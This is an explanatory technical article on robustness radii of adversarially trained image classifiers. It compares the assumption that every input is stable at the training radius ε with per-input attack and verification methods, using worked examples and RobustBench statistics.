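# Fixed and Per-Input Robustness Radii for Adversarially Trained Classifiers

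## What is a robustness radius, and what does it mean to certify one?

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier maps a picture's pixel values to a label such as "frog" or "truck". Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The points where two labels tie for the highest score form the decision boundary.

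These networks do well on ordinary test pictures, but someone with access to the network can usually take a picture it classifies correctly, change the pixels by amounts too small to see, and get a different label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so test accuracy gives little information about them.

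The robustness radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Adversarial training, the best-known way of making a classifier harder to fool, trains on perturbed pictures and uses one maximum perturbation size, ε, for all of them. This does not guarantee that every input has a radius of at least ε in the trained model. The radius can instead be examined separately for each input. Comparing the two approaches requires clear definitions, because people use "robust" for the true radius, for the distance to a differently labeled point that an attack found, and for a distance within which the label has been proved not to change. These three distances can differ greatly.

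### Measuring a change

If δ is the change to x, the new input is x + δ. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ball of radius r around x contains every point x + δ whose δ has norm at most r. This ball is round in ℓ2 and a box in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit suits an attacker who makes many tiny changes at once, while an ℓ2 limit caps their combined size. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception.

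An ℓ2 change of length 1 is enough to move one pixel through all 255 levels of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The radii usually used in training and testing are of this order or smaller. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets ε to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. These thresholds come from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. The choice of ε therefore depends on a judgement about the images, not on the particular model.

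A radius means very little without its norm, because a perturbation can be within the limit under one norm and far outside it under another. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but the shift has ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Conversely, a perturbation that changes a single coordinate by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

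### Bounds from above and from below

For a classifier f, the robustness radius at x is

$$R(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) define this quantity as the robustness radius in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. The formula uses an infimum rather than a minimum because there may be no nearest differently labelled point. A point on the boundary can keep the old label while every point just past it has the new one. This distinction matters little in practice, and R(x) is usually called the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that alters the prediction. Its value is specific to one model, one input and one norm.

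Definitions of the radius differ for misclassified inputs. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, set it to zero. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measure the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently from the true label, which is also zero when the input is misclassified. The formula above doesn't use the true label, so a misclassified input can have a large radius. All three definitions agree when the classifier is right. The definition based on the prediction has the practical advantage that it also applies when the true label is unknown, as it is for almost every input a deployed model receives.

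Computing R(x) exactly is hard. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether any adversarial example lies within a given ℓ∞ distance of x is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type built from sums, multiplications and the function max(z, 0). No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, so researchers work with bounds on R(x) for large networks.

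An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Suppose one returns a point x′ with a different label. That point is among those over which the infimum runs, so R(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖. The right-hand side is the attack distance. A better search may bring it down, though never below R(x). A certificate works from the other side: it is a proof that the prediction stays constant on a ball of radius r around x, and it gives R(x) ≥ r. This proved number is the certified radius. Together,

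$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; R(x) \;\le\; \text{attack distance}.$$

An attack may fail because it searched badly, so its failure does not prove that a prediction is robust. Whether a failed certification proves the prediction is vulnerable depends on the method. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether any perturbation of size r changes the label, from conservative ones. A conservative method either certifies the input or returns no certificate, and it may return none even when the prediction is stable. Some certificates hold only with high probability, as in randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

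Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that the proofs assume real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round. Even when the formula is exact, rounding can make the computed radius too large, and the supposedly certified ball may then contain an adversarial example.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes an image of a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and has a certified radius of 0.5 at that image, every image within a distance of 0.5 from it gets the same wrong label. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require the true answer to be available when the model runs, and no current method comes close to that. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. One network may be hard to fool even though no one can prove it, while another may have a provable radius at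 every input, but only a tiny one.

### A radius worked out by hand

Linear classifiers are the standard case in which everything is exact. Take two-dimensional inputs and let f(x) be the sign of w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, here 5‖δ‖₂. The sign cannot flip while 5‖δ‖₂ is smaller than |w·x + b|, so

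$$R_2(x) \ge \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Equality holds because a step straight towards the line, parallel to w, changes the score as much as any step of that length can. At (1, 1) the score is 2 and the bound is 2/5 = 0.4. The step (−0.24, −0.32) has length exactly 0.4 and lands on the line at (0.76, 0.68), since 3(0.76) + 4(0.68) = 5. Points further in that direction have the other label.

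For ℓ∞, the same argument gives a radius of |w·x + b|/7, because the score can change by at most r(|3| + |4|) = 7r when no coordinate moves by more than r. The 2025 paper *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* derives both formulas for a linear classifier applied to a linear projection of the input, and obtains a separate radius for each example.

The table lists three points, all on the positive side of the line. Its last column comes from a deliberately poor attack that changes only the second coordinate and so has to move each point a distance of score/4.

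| Point | Score w·x + b | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ2 attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 20 | 2.86 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The ℓ2 radii of this one model differ by a factor of fifty. The claim that "this classifier has an ℓ2 radius of 0.3" is true at (3, 4) and (1, 1) but false at (0.6, 0.9). The same claim about the ℓ∞ radius is true only at (3, 4), because the radius at (1, 1) is 0.29.

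The raw score can't replace the distance, because multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten but leaves the boundary and all the radii unchanged.

### Where the single ε enters training

The formulation of adversarial training that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let θ be the network's parameters, L the loss (a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability), and D the distribution that produces labelled examples. Training aims to solve

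$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization models the attacker by searching the ball of radius ε around x for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst losses. The radius ε, called the training radius, is the same for every example, so a picture deep inside its class and a picture that barely belongs there get balls of the same size.

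Mądry and colleagues observe that a small enough adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds, which makes it tempting to treat ε as the model's radius. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label y. When this loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, y has more than half of the probability, so the model predicts y. If the worst loss in the ε-ball around x is below ln 2, the model predicts y at every point in that ball, and R(x) ≥ ε.

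That argument applies to a single input, but the training objective is an average over inputs. By Markov's inequality, an average worst-case loss of 0.07 still allows about one input in ten to lie above the threshold. Also, nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so training uses the perturbation found by a few steps of an attack. As Brau and colleagues put it, training then minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The measured loss can therefore be low at the end of training even if the loss is much higher at some point in the ball that the attack didn't find.

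### Counting inputs at a given radius

Papers seldom list radii one by one. They fix a radius and report a share of the test set. Two such shares recur.

Empirical robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions did not change under any attempted attack of size ε. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions have been proved stable at that radius. The quantity of interest is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and truly stable, which lies between these two. Wang and colleagues call it astuteness and note that it cannot be measured directly without a way to certify radii.

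For the same model, norm, test set and radius ε, empirical robust accuracy is always at least as large as certified accuracy. An input counts towards certified accuracy if the model labels it correctly and there is a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label. No attack within that radius can succeed on such an input, so it also counts towards empirical robust accuracy. Other inputs may count only towards empirical robust accuracy, because they survive every attack tried but nobody has a proof for them. Croce and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certification methods give a lower bound, which is often very loose if certification played no part in training.

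The three points above show how empirical and certified accuracy can differ. Suppose the true label of each is positive, so the classifier gets all three right. The ℓ∞ radii in the table also serve as conservative ℓ2 certificates, since an ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, the poor attack breaks only (0.6, 0.9), for an empirical robust accuracy of two thirds, while the conservative certificates cover only (3, 4), for a certified accuracy of one third. The true robust accuracy is two thirds, which matches the empirical figure. At 0.45 the two reported figures are unchanged, but the true robust accuracy has dropped to one third, which matches the certified figure. It dropped because (1, 1) has a radius of 0.4, though the attack doesn't break that point until 0.5. A reader could not tell these two situations apart from the reported percentages alone.

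### The fixed-radius assumption and its rival

Read literally, "the model has radius ε everywhere" is false for any classifier worth having. Wang and colleagues note that only a constant classifier, one that returns the same label for every input, has a positive lower bound on its radius at all points. Any other classifier has a boundary, and R(x) shrinks to zero as x approaches it. The claim has to concern the inputs that the model will actually receive. If Q is the distribution of those inputs and the model's training radius was ε, the fixed-radius assumption says

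$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[R(x)\ge \varepsilon\big]=1.$$

A weaker version replaces 1 with a stated share such as 0.95. Both versions depend on Q, which may differ from the distribution that produced the training data.

The alternative is per-input search, which runs an attack or a verifier (a program that tries to prove stability) on each input as it arrives to bound R(x), and accepts the prediction as stable at ε only if the bound exceeds ε. Marro and Lombardi's version, Counter-Attack, attacks the incoming input, returns the classifier's label if the attack distance is greater than ε, and otherwise flags the input for a slower model or a person. With an exact attack, the rule also catches inputs that an opponent has already altered. If x′ lies within ε of an original x and has a different label, then x lies within ε of x′, so the search from x′ finds a change of label and the rule flags x′.

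When the tools are inexact, the possible mistakes depend on the kind of bound. A rule that accepts an input only when a proved lower bound exceeds ε never accepts wrongly, but it flags some stable inputs. A rule that uses an attack distance instead has a counterexample for every input it flags, but it may make false approvals, meaning that it accepts an input at a radius larger than the input's true one, as happened with the poor attack on (1, 1) at 0.45. The fixed-radius assumption accepts every input without running a search on it, so its rate of false approvals is exactly the probability under Q that R(x) < ε.

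## Does adversarial training at radius ε give every input a radius of ε?

Adversarial training at radius ε does not give every input a radius of ε. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 labels 93.68% of the test images correctly, but an attacker can use changes within that limit to make it mislabel about another 20% of the test images. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a change in the data cannot be the cause.

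### What training leaves open

The attack used during training can miss the worst point in a ball. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. In a demonstration that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, one adversarially trained network classifies 29 of the first 50 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under plain PGD at 8/255. Two stronger attacks, run in turn, reduce that number to 27 and then 26, so at least three images that survived plain PGD had an adversarial example within that radius. Attacks used during training are usually weaker still, because they must run on every image in every pass through the data. Solving the min-max problem exactly is not a practical alternative, because Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training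 is a harder kind of problem than attacking a finished network.

Minimizing the average loss can also favor a classifier that leaves one input with a radius below ε over one that gives every input a radius of at least ε. Suppose there are ten training pictures and ten labels. If the worst loss in each picture's ε-ball is 0.5, the true label has at least 60% of the probability throughout the ball, so all ten pictures have a radius of at least ε. Now suppose the worst loss is 0.05 for nine pictures and 3 for the tenth. At the tenth picture's worst point, the true label has only 5% of the probability, so one of the other nine labels must have more, and the picture has an adversarial example. The average loss is 0.5 in the first case and 0.345 in the second, so the second case is better by the training objective.

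If a training picture has radius ε, a new picture at distance d from it has a radius of at least ε − d, by the triangle inequality. This bound guarantees nothing once d exceeds ε, and two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 in some pixel. A new photograph therefore gets no guarantee from its neighbours in the training set, and its stability depends on how well the network generalizes.

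Some real inputs may also lie close to the decision boundary, where the radius shrinks to zero. Ambiguous photographs are less rare in real data than blends of a frog and a truck, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that the boundary stays at least ε away from all of them.

### Robust accuracy as a test of the assumption

Robust accuracy measures how often the assumption holds. If a model's empirical robust accuracy at ε is 70%, the claim "correct and stable" fails on at least 30% of the test inputs, and a better attack would reveal more failures.

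That 30% mixes mistakes with instability. Write A for the accuracy on unchanged inputs and A_ε for the robust accuracy. Then

$$1-A_\varepsilon = (1-A) + (A-A_\varepsilon).$$

The term 1 − A is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, and A − A_ε is the share that it gets right until an attack changes the label. Only inputs in the second group are known to have a radius below ε. The fixed-radius assumption is only about whether predictions are stable, and a wrong prediction can be very stable. Evaluations of robust accuracy don't need to attack images that the model already gets wrong, so the radii of those images remain unknown. The assumption therefore fails for at least a share A − A_ε of the test set, and possibly more.

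The next table shows this calculation for the top model in four categories. The accuracies come from the tables that Croce and colleagues keep with the RobustBench software, and the last three columns are calculated from them. The RobustBench tables were last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels.

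| Benchmark and attack size | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Wrong without attack | Right but unstable | Unstable share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.32% | 19.97% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 4.46% | 10.57% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 24.78% | 32.56% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 21.38% | 18.94% | 24.1% |

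The ImageNet model's robust accuracy is 14 points below that of the CIFAR-10 model in the first row, almost entirely because it misclassifies more unperturbed images. The share of images classified correctly without the attack but incorrectly under it is about 19% on ImageNet and 20% on CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet attack is only half as large.

The same split can also change which model ranks higher. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that combines an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, makes fewer plain errors on CIFAR-10 than the model in the first row (4.81% against 6.32%), but attacks of 8/255 overturn 26.8% of its correct answers. MixedNUTS is therefore the better choice if only accuracy on clean images matters, but not if the user intends to rely on the radius.

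These are the best models, and typical ones do worse. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 on the leaderboard in July 2026, with a mean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. An average of 34% of test images were therefore classified correctly but unstable. For the 30 ImageNet models, the means were 73.12% and 46.69%, so the corresponding share was 26%. None of the models was newer than 2024.

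Bunzel's robust accuracy figures for the top models are somewhat higher than RobustBench's. For the CIFAR-10 model MeanSparse, Bunzel gives 75.28% and RobustBench gives 73.10%. For its ImageNet counterpart, the figures are 62.12% and 58.92%. This is probably because Bunzel uses the result of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while RobustBench is meant to list the best known estimate for each model and accepts results from attacks tailored to it. If so, about 220 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images withstood AutoAttack but not the tailored attacks. Robust accuracy can realistically still fall by about two percentage points for a model that people have already attacked hard.

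In the RobustBench tables, the most robust CIFAR-10 model from 2019 misclassified 10% of the test images and was unstable on another 30%. The best model from 2024 misclassified 6% and was unstable on another 20%. That is a large improvement, but adversarial training is still far from giving every input a radius of ε.

### Radii measured one image at a time

Robust accuracy shows how many radii fall below ε, but not how far each radius is from ε. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured each image's radius with a complete verifier, which gives an exact answer if it has enough time and memory. They searched a grid of 200 ℓ∞ perturbation sizes, from 0.001 to 0.399, for the largest at which the verifier could prove that the label stays correct, using a parallel form of binary search to reduce the number of runs. The result is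 a certified radius. If the verifier finishes all its runs, the true radius is at most 0.002 larger.

They started with 12 small networks that other researchers often use to test verifiers. All 12 were trained non-adversarially on MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those the network misclassified. This left 2,301 image-network pairs, and the verifier determined the radius to the precision of the grid in all but 2.6% of them.

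The radii varied so much within each network that the ranking of the networks depends on ε. At ε = 0.012, a size common in earlier work, one network was stable on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was stable on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks the radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Most radii are then modest and a few are much larger. If this holds, two numbers settle how often any claimed radius fails:

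$$\Pr[R(x)<\varepsilon] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\varepsilon-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln R(x), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the median radius is 0.05 and σ is 0.5 (invented values, but of a plausible size). Then 3% of inputs have a radius below 0.02, and 15% have one below 0.03. The formula gives a positive failure rate for every positive ε, however small, so a network with log-normal radii has no radius that holds at every input.

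The evidence shows only that the radii are compatible with a log-normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. With at most 100 images per network and data set, the test can easily miss a moderate departure from the log-normal shape, especially in the lower tail, where the most fragile inputs are.

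The log-normal pattern mostly disappears in adversarially trained networks, where the fixed-radius assumption is supposed to apply. The team took the two MNIST networks with the smallest and largest median radius and retrained each adversarially, once with a single-step attack at ε = 0.2 and once with PGD at ε = 0.3. On test images, all four new networks failed the log-normal test that the originals had passed. The study also covers other architectures and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), both with a training radius of 8/255. Of its 20 adversarially trained networks, eight passed on test images and nine failed. The test did not make sense for the other three because some certified radii were zero. Four of the eight passes came from CIFAR-10 networks for which the verifier got no result on roughly half of the images. So there is no general formula yet for how often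 an input's radius falls below ε in an adversarially trained network.

Bosman and colleagues report that adversarial training increased the radii for nearly all of the fully connected networks, the simplest type. Radii increased across the whole distribution, not just for the most fragile images. Among the convolutional MNIST networks (the type more commonly used for images), they saw a clear gain only in one trained at ε = 0.3. Its test accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 98.6% under ordinary training. They think loose bounds may have hidden gains in the others.

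Loose bounds make this question hard to answer, because adversarial training makes a network harder to verify as well as harder to fool. For one of the MNIST networks, the number of runs that timed out rose about 60-fold. On the harder data sets, the verifier often left a wide gap between the largest size it could prove safe and the smallest size at which it found an adversarial example. The gap averaged 0.029 in a traffic-sign network with PGD training at 8/255 (0.031), and 0.046 in a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Where the gap is wider than the training radius, nobody can tell for many of these images whether the true radius reaches ε. On these data sets, attacks can show that the assumption fails for particular inputs, but exact verification can't yet measure the full distribution of radii.

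Bosman and colleagues also tested whether images the network had trained on have larger radii than new ones. They found no significant difference for the 12 ordinary MNIST networks or for the adversarially trained networks they compared. This is mildly reassuring about new inputs, and it suggests that memorized training images aren't the only cause of the shortfall. But with two samples of 100 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a difference at the usual 5% level only if the cumulative curves are at least about 19 percentage points apart somewhere. It would probably not have detected a ten-point drop in the share of stable images.

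Some images are easier to protect than others, but an image's radius on one network is a poor guide to its radius on another. The team ranked the images by radius under each of the 12 ordinary networks and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over pairs of networks was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.39, an image's rank under one network accounts for only about 15% of the variation in its rank under another. Networks with similar architectures tended to produce more similar rankings.

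### A reported mean distance below ε

*Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as locally linear and steps towards the nearest boundary, to estimate how far CIFAR-10 images lie from the decision boundary. For a ResNet18 adversarially trained in ℓ∞, the mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.0139, which the paper notes is less than the ε used in training. Taken at face value, this would mean that the average image falls short of ε, not just a minority, so the failure would be much worse than robust accuracy suggests.

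The mean radius of 0.0139 is doubtful. The same table gives 0.0227 for a ResNet18 with ordinary training, which would mean that adversarial training brought the boundary closer. Yet when Garaev and colleagues attacked both networks with ℓ∞ PGD, the adversarially trained one kept 57% accuracy and the ordinary one 7%. If the mean radius is 0.0139, then by Markov's inequality at most 44% of images can have a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) or more. If the PGD attack had that size, which is customary, then either it missed adversarial examples on at least 13% of the images or the DeepFool distances are wrong.

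This network's accuracy on unchanged images is also unusually high, at 94%. No ResNet-18 in the RobustBench tables for 8/255 exceeds about 89%, which suggests that this network's adversarial training was weak or used a small ε. Garaev and colleagues rightly conclude from the result that the distance measurement may be unreliable.

The assumption is about the lower tail of the distribution, which even a sound mean hardly constrains, because a few images with very large distances can pull the mean far above ε while many others remain below it. Their larger ResNet50, also with ℓ∞ training, has a mean distance of 0.303, almost ten times 8/255. But PGD at 0.025 lowers its accuracy from 87% to 68%, so nearly a fifth of the images have a radius below 0.025.

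### Training at a larger ε than the attack

If networks tend to fall short of their training radius, a natural remedy is to train at a larger one. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at each multiple of 1/255 up to 12/255 and attacked each network with 20-step PGD at a range of sizes. For every attack size from 1/255 to 6/255, the best network had been trained at a radius larger than the attack. The best ε was 2/255 against attacks of 1/255, 5/255 against attacks of 3/255, and 11/255 against attacks of 6/255. Some of their results are below, as the percentage of test images still classified correctly.

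| Attack size | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85 | 79.08 | 76.69 | 71.01 |
| 4/255 | 56.39 | 65.46 | 68.50 | 65.20 |
| 8/255 | 19.37 | 36.20 | 48.77 | 52.53 |
| 12/255 | 4.28 | 15.48 | 31.17 | 39.27 |

The diagonal of the table tests the fixed-radius assumption, because it shows how each network performs against attacks at its own training radius. The share of images that the network classifies correctly even under attack falls from 77.85% at ε = 2/255 to 39.27% at ε = 12/255. Training at a larger radius gives more robustness in absolute terms, but the training radius becomes a less accurate description of each input's radius. For the network trained at 12/255, assuming that every input has a radius of 12/255 would be wrong, or would rely on a wrong prediction, for at least 61% of the test images.

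Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means choosing the attack size that matters and then raising the training ε until the error under that attack stops falling. At 8/255 this raises accuracy under attack by almost four points, from 48.77% to 52.53%. For a larger network, a WideResNet, the gain is about one point. Raising ε further does harm. The network trained at 12/255 is the worst of the four against attacks of 2/255, a sixth of its training radius. It fails on 29% of images there, although it would misclassify some of those without any attack. Training at a larger radius than one claims therefore helps somewhat, but it does not make the claim true. PGD with 20 steps is a fairly weak test by current standards, and a stronger attack would lower accuracy throughout and might change the best ε.

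### The same recipe with another random seed

Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data at random, so two runs of the same procedure at the same ε produce different networks if their random seeds differ. Under the fixed-radius assumption, both networks should still have the same radius, because the radius depends only on the training procedure and ε.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then gave a verifier five minutes per image to prove stability on 100 test images. Accuracy barely varied across the networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a proof at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation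 of 28.9 points.

The study used ordinary training, with no ε. Adversarial training directly affects the radii and may well produce networks that resemble each other more, but the study can't settle that. Because it counts proofs, it also can't distinguish a network that is merely hard to verify from one that is easy to fool.

The average share of images with a proof fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or roughly 30 points for each 0.001. The 28.9-point spread between seeds at 0.007 is therefore about what one would get if the typical radius differed by 0.001, one seventh of the radius under test, from one network to the next. That difference is real but not extreme, and it looks extreme because 0.007 falls on the steepest part of the curve, where a small shift in radius moves many images across the threshold. A fixed threshold has this effect wherever many radii lie close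 to it, and an adversarially trained network could have many radii close to its ε.

Le and Cao ran a second experiment on recognizing frost in pictures of the Martian surface. The spread there was smaller, at most 11.8 points. They also split the images into two halves and asked whether a network with many proofs on one half had many on the other. On MNIST it did, with correlations of at least 0.966, so the differences came from the networks rather than the choice of images. On the Mars pictures the correlation fell as low as 0.311. They conclude that picking a lucky seed is unsound. The Mars evidence for this is thin, because with only ten networks a correlation below about 0.63 can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level. The MNIST results are evidence against this conclusion, since someone who picked the best seed on one half of the images would have done well on the other. Even so,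 one can't quote the best seed's figure as a property of the training method.

They also list 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and argue that changing the seed alone could produce differences of that size. The warning is fair, but those papers mostly used networks trained specifically to be certifiable, and the spread across seeds may be different for such networks.

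Can a radius belong to a training recipe at all, then? Strictly it can't, since R(x) depends on the finished network and on the input. For a network with seed s, one can define the share of inputs that are stable at ε,

$$p_s(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[R_s(x)\ge\varepsilon\big],$$

and a recipe then has a distribution of such shares over seeds. "This recipe usually gives stability at 8/255 on 70 to 75% of inputs" would be a meaningful claim, and one that people could test by training many networks. The leaderboard figures don't test it, because each describes one network. Nor does the ε in the recipe's name: it records the size of the perturbations during training, and the size of the radius afterwards is a separate measurement.

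### The case for assuming it anyway

The assumption has two things in its favour. It costs nothing to apply, and it is true of many inputs.

Using ε as the radius for every input only requires reading it off the training settings, whereas searching for each input's radius can be very slow. Bosman and colleagues tried several ways of running their verifier, and even the fastest averaged 74 minutes per MNIST image, on networks far smaller than any on the leaderboard. Attacks are much faster. The two stronger attacks in the RobustBench demonstration took 17 seconds for 50 images, or about a third of a second per image, but even that may be too slow for a system that has to label a stream of video.

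Bunzel estimates that adversarially trained models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. This loss isn't a particular objection to assuming that every input has a radius of ε, because a per-input search on an adversarially trained model comes with the same loss.

On CIFAR-10, 79% of the best model's correct predictions withstand every known attack at radius 8/255, and the figure is 89% for ℓ2 attacks at radius 0.5. An ordinary network in the same tables has an accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. So someone who knows only that a good model was trained at 8/255 can reasonably guess that a given correct prediction is probably stable at that radius, but would have no grounds for this guess with an ordinary network.

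The evidence shows at most that an input probably has a radius of ε, and assuming that every input does gives no way to identify the unstable predictions. Among 1,000 correct answers from the best CIFAR-10 model, about 213 have a known adversarial example within 8/255, and assuming this radius would mean wrongly treating all 213 as stable. Across all test images, including misclassified ones, the rate of such errors is at least 20%. A search at each input has to lower that rate to be worth its computing time.

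## How is the radius at a single input found?

Finding the radius at an input x is a constrained minimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\neq l} f_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_l(x+\delta),\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

Here f_j is the network's score for label j, l is the label it gives to x, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, prefer solving this problem to attacking at a fixed size, partly because a preset ε can be far from any actual radius. They measured the radii of 85 ImageNet images using a perceptual distance, which compares images by a network's internal activations. Every radius was much smaller than 0.5, the ε that earlier work had used for that distance.

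The first constraint makes the problem hard. A network's scores can vary in complicated ways, so the region with other labels can have almost any shape. A search that follows the gradient may therefore reach a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest, in which case the attack distance is larger than the radius.

A two-dimensional classifier shows how this happens. Suppose its label is the sign of 1 − x₁ − 4x₂² and the input is the origin, where the score is 1. The boundary is a parabola whose nearest points to the origin are (0.125, ±0.468), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.484. The gradient at the origin points along the x₁-axis, which meets the boundary only at (1, 0), at a distance of 1.

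### Stepping to a linearised boundary

Write g_j = f_l − f_j for the lead of the current label over a rival j. At each step DeepFool replaces every g_j by its tangent plane, picks the rival whose plane reaches zero soonest, and moves straight there:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{g_j(x^{(k)})}{\|\nabla g_j(x^{(k)})\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_j(x^{(k)}).$$

The algorithm stops once the label changes. On a linear classifier, the first step is exact. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (1, 1), the step is −(2/25)(3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32), the same perturbation as in the hand calculation.

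DeepFool needs very little computation. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that it takes about three steps. With C labels and K steps, it needs 2CK forward and backward passes, or about 60 for CIFAR-10.

DeepFool's weakness is its stopping rule, which never checks whether a closer adversarial example exists. On the parabola, it jumps to (1, 0) and returns a distance of 1, more than twice the true radius. On a CIFAR-10 network, Brau and colleagues measured a mean DeepFool distance of 0.346. When they used the shortest distance found by any of three attacks for each image, the mean was 0.283, so DeepFool's mean was at least 22% too high. Both means cover only images fairly close to the boundary.

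FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also linearises the boundary repeatedly. Liang and colleagues explain that it projects onto the part of the linearised boundary within the valid pixel range, whereas basic DeepFool ignores that range.

### Penalising a label that has not changed

The Carlini–Wagner attack moves the constraint into the objective. In the form that Brau and colleagues use, it minimises

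$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ f_l(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq l}f_j(x+\delta)\Big\}.$$

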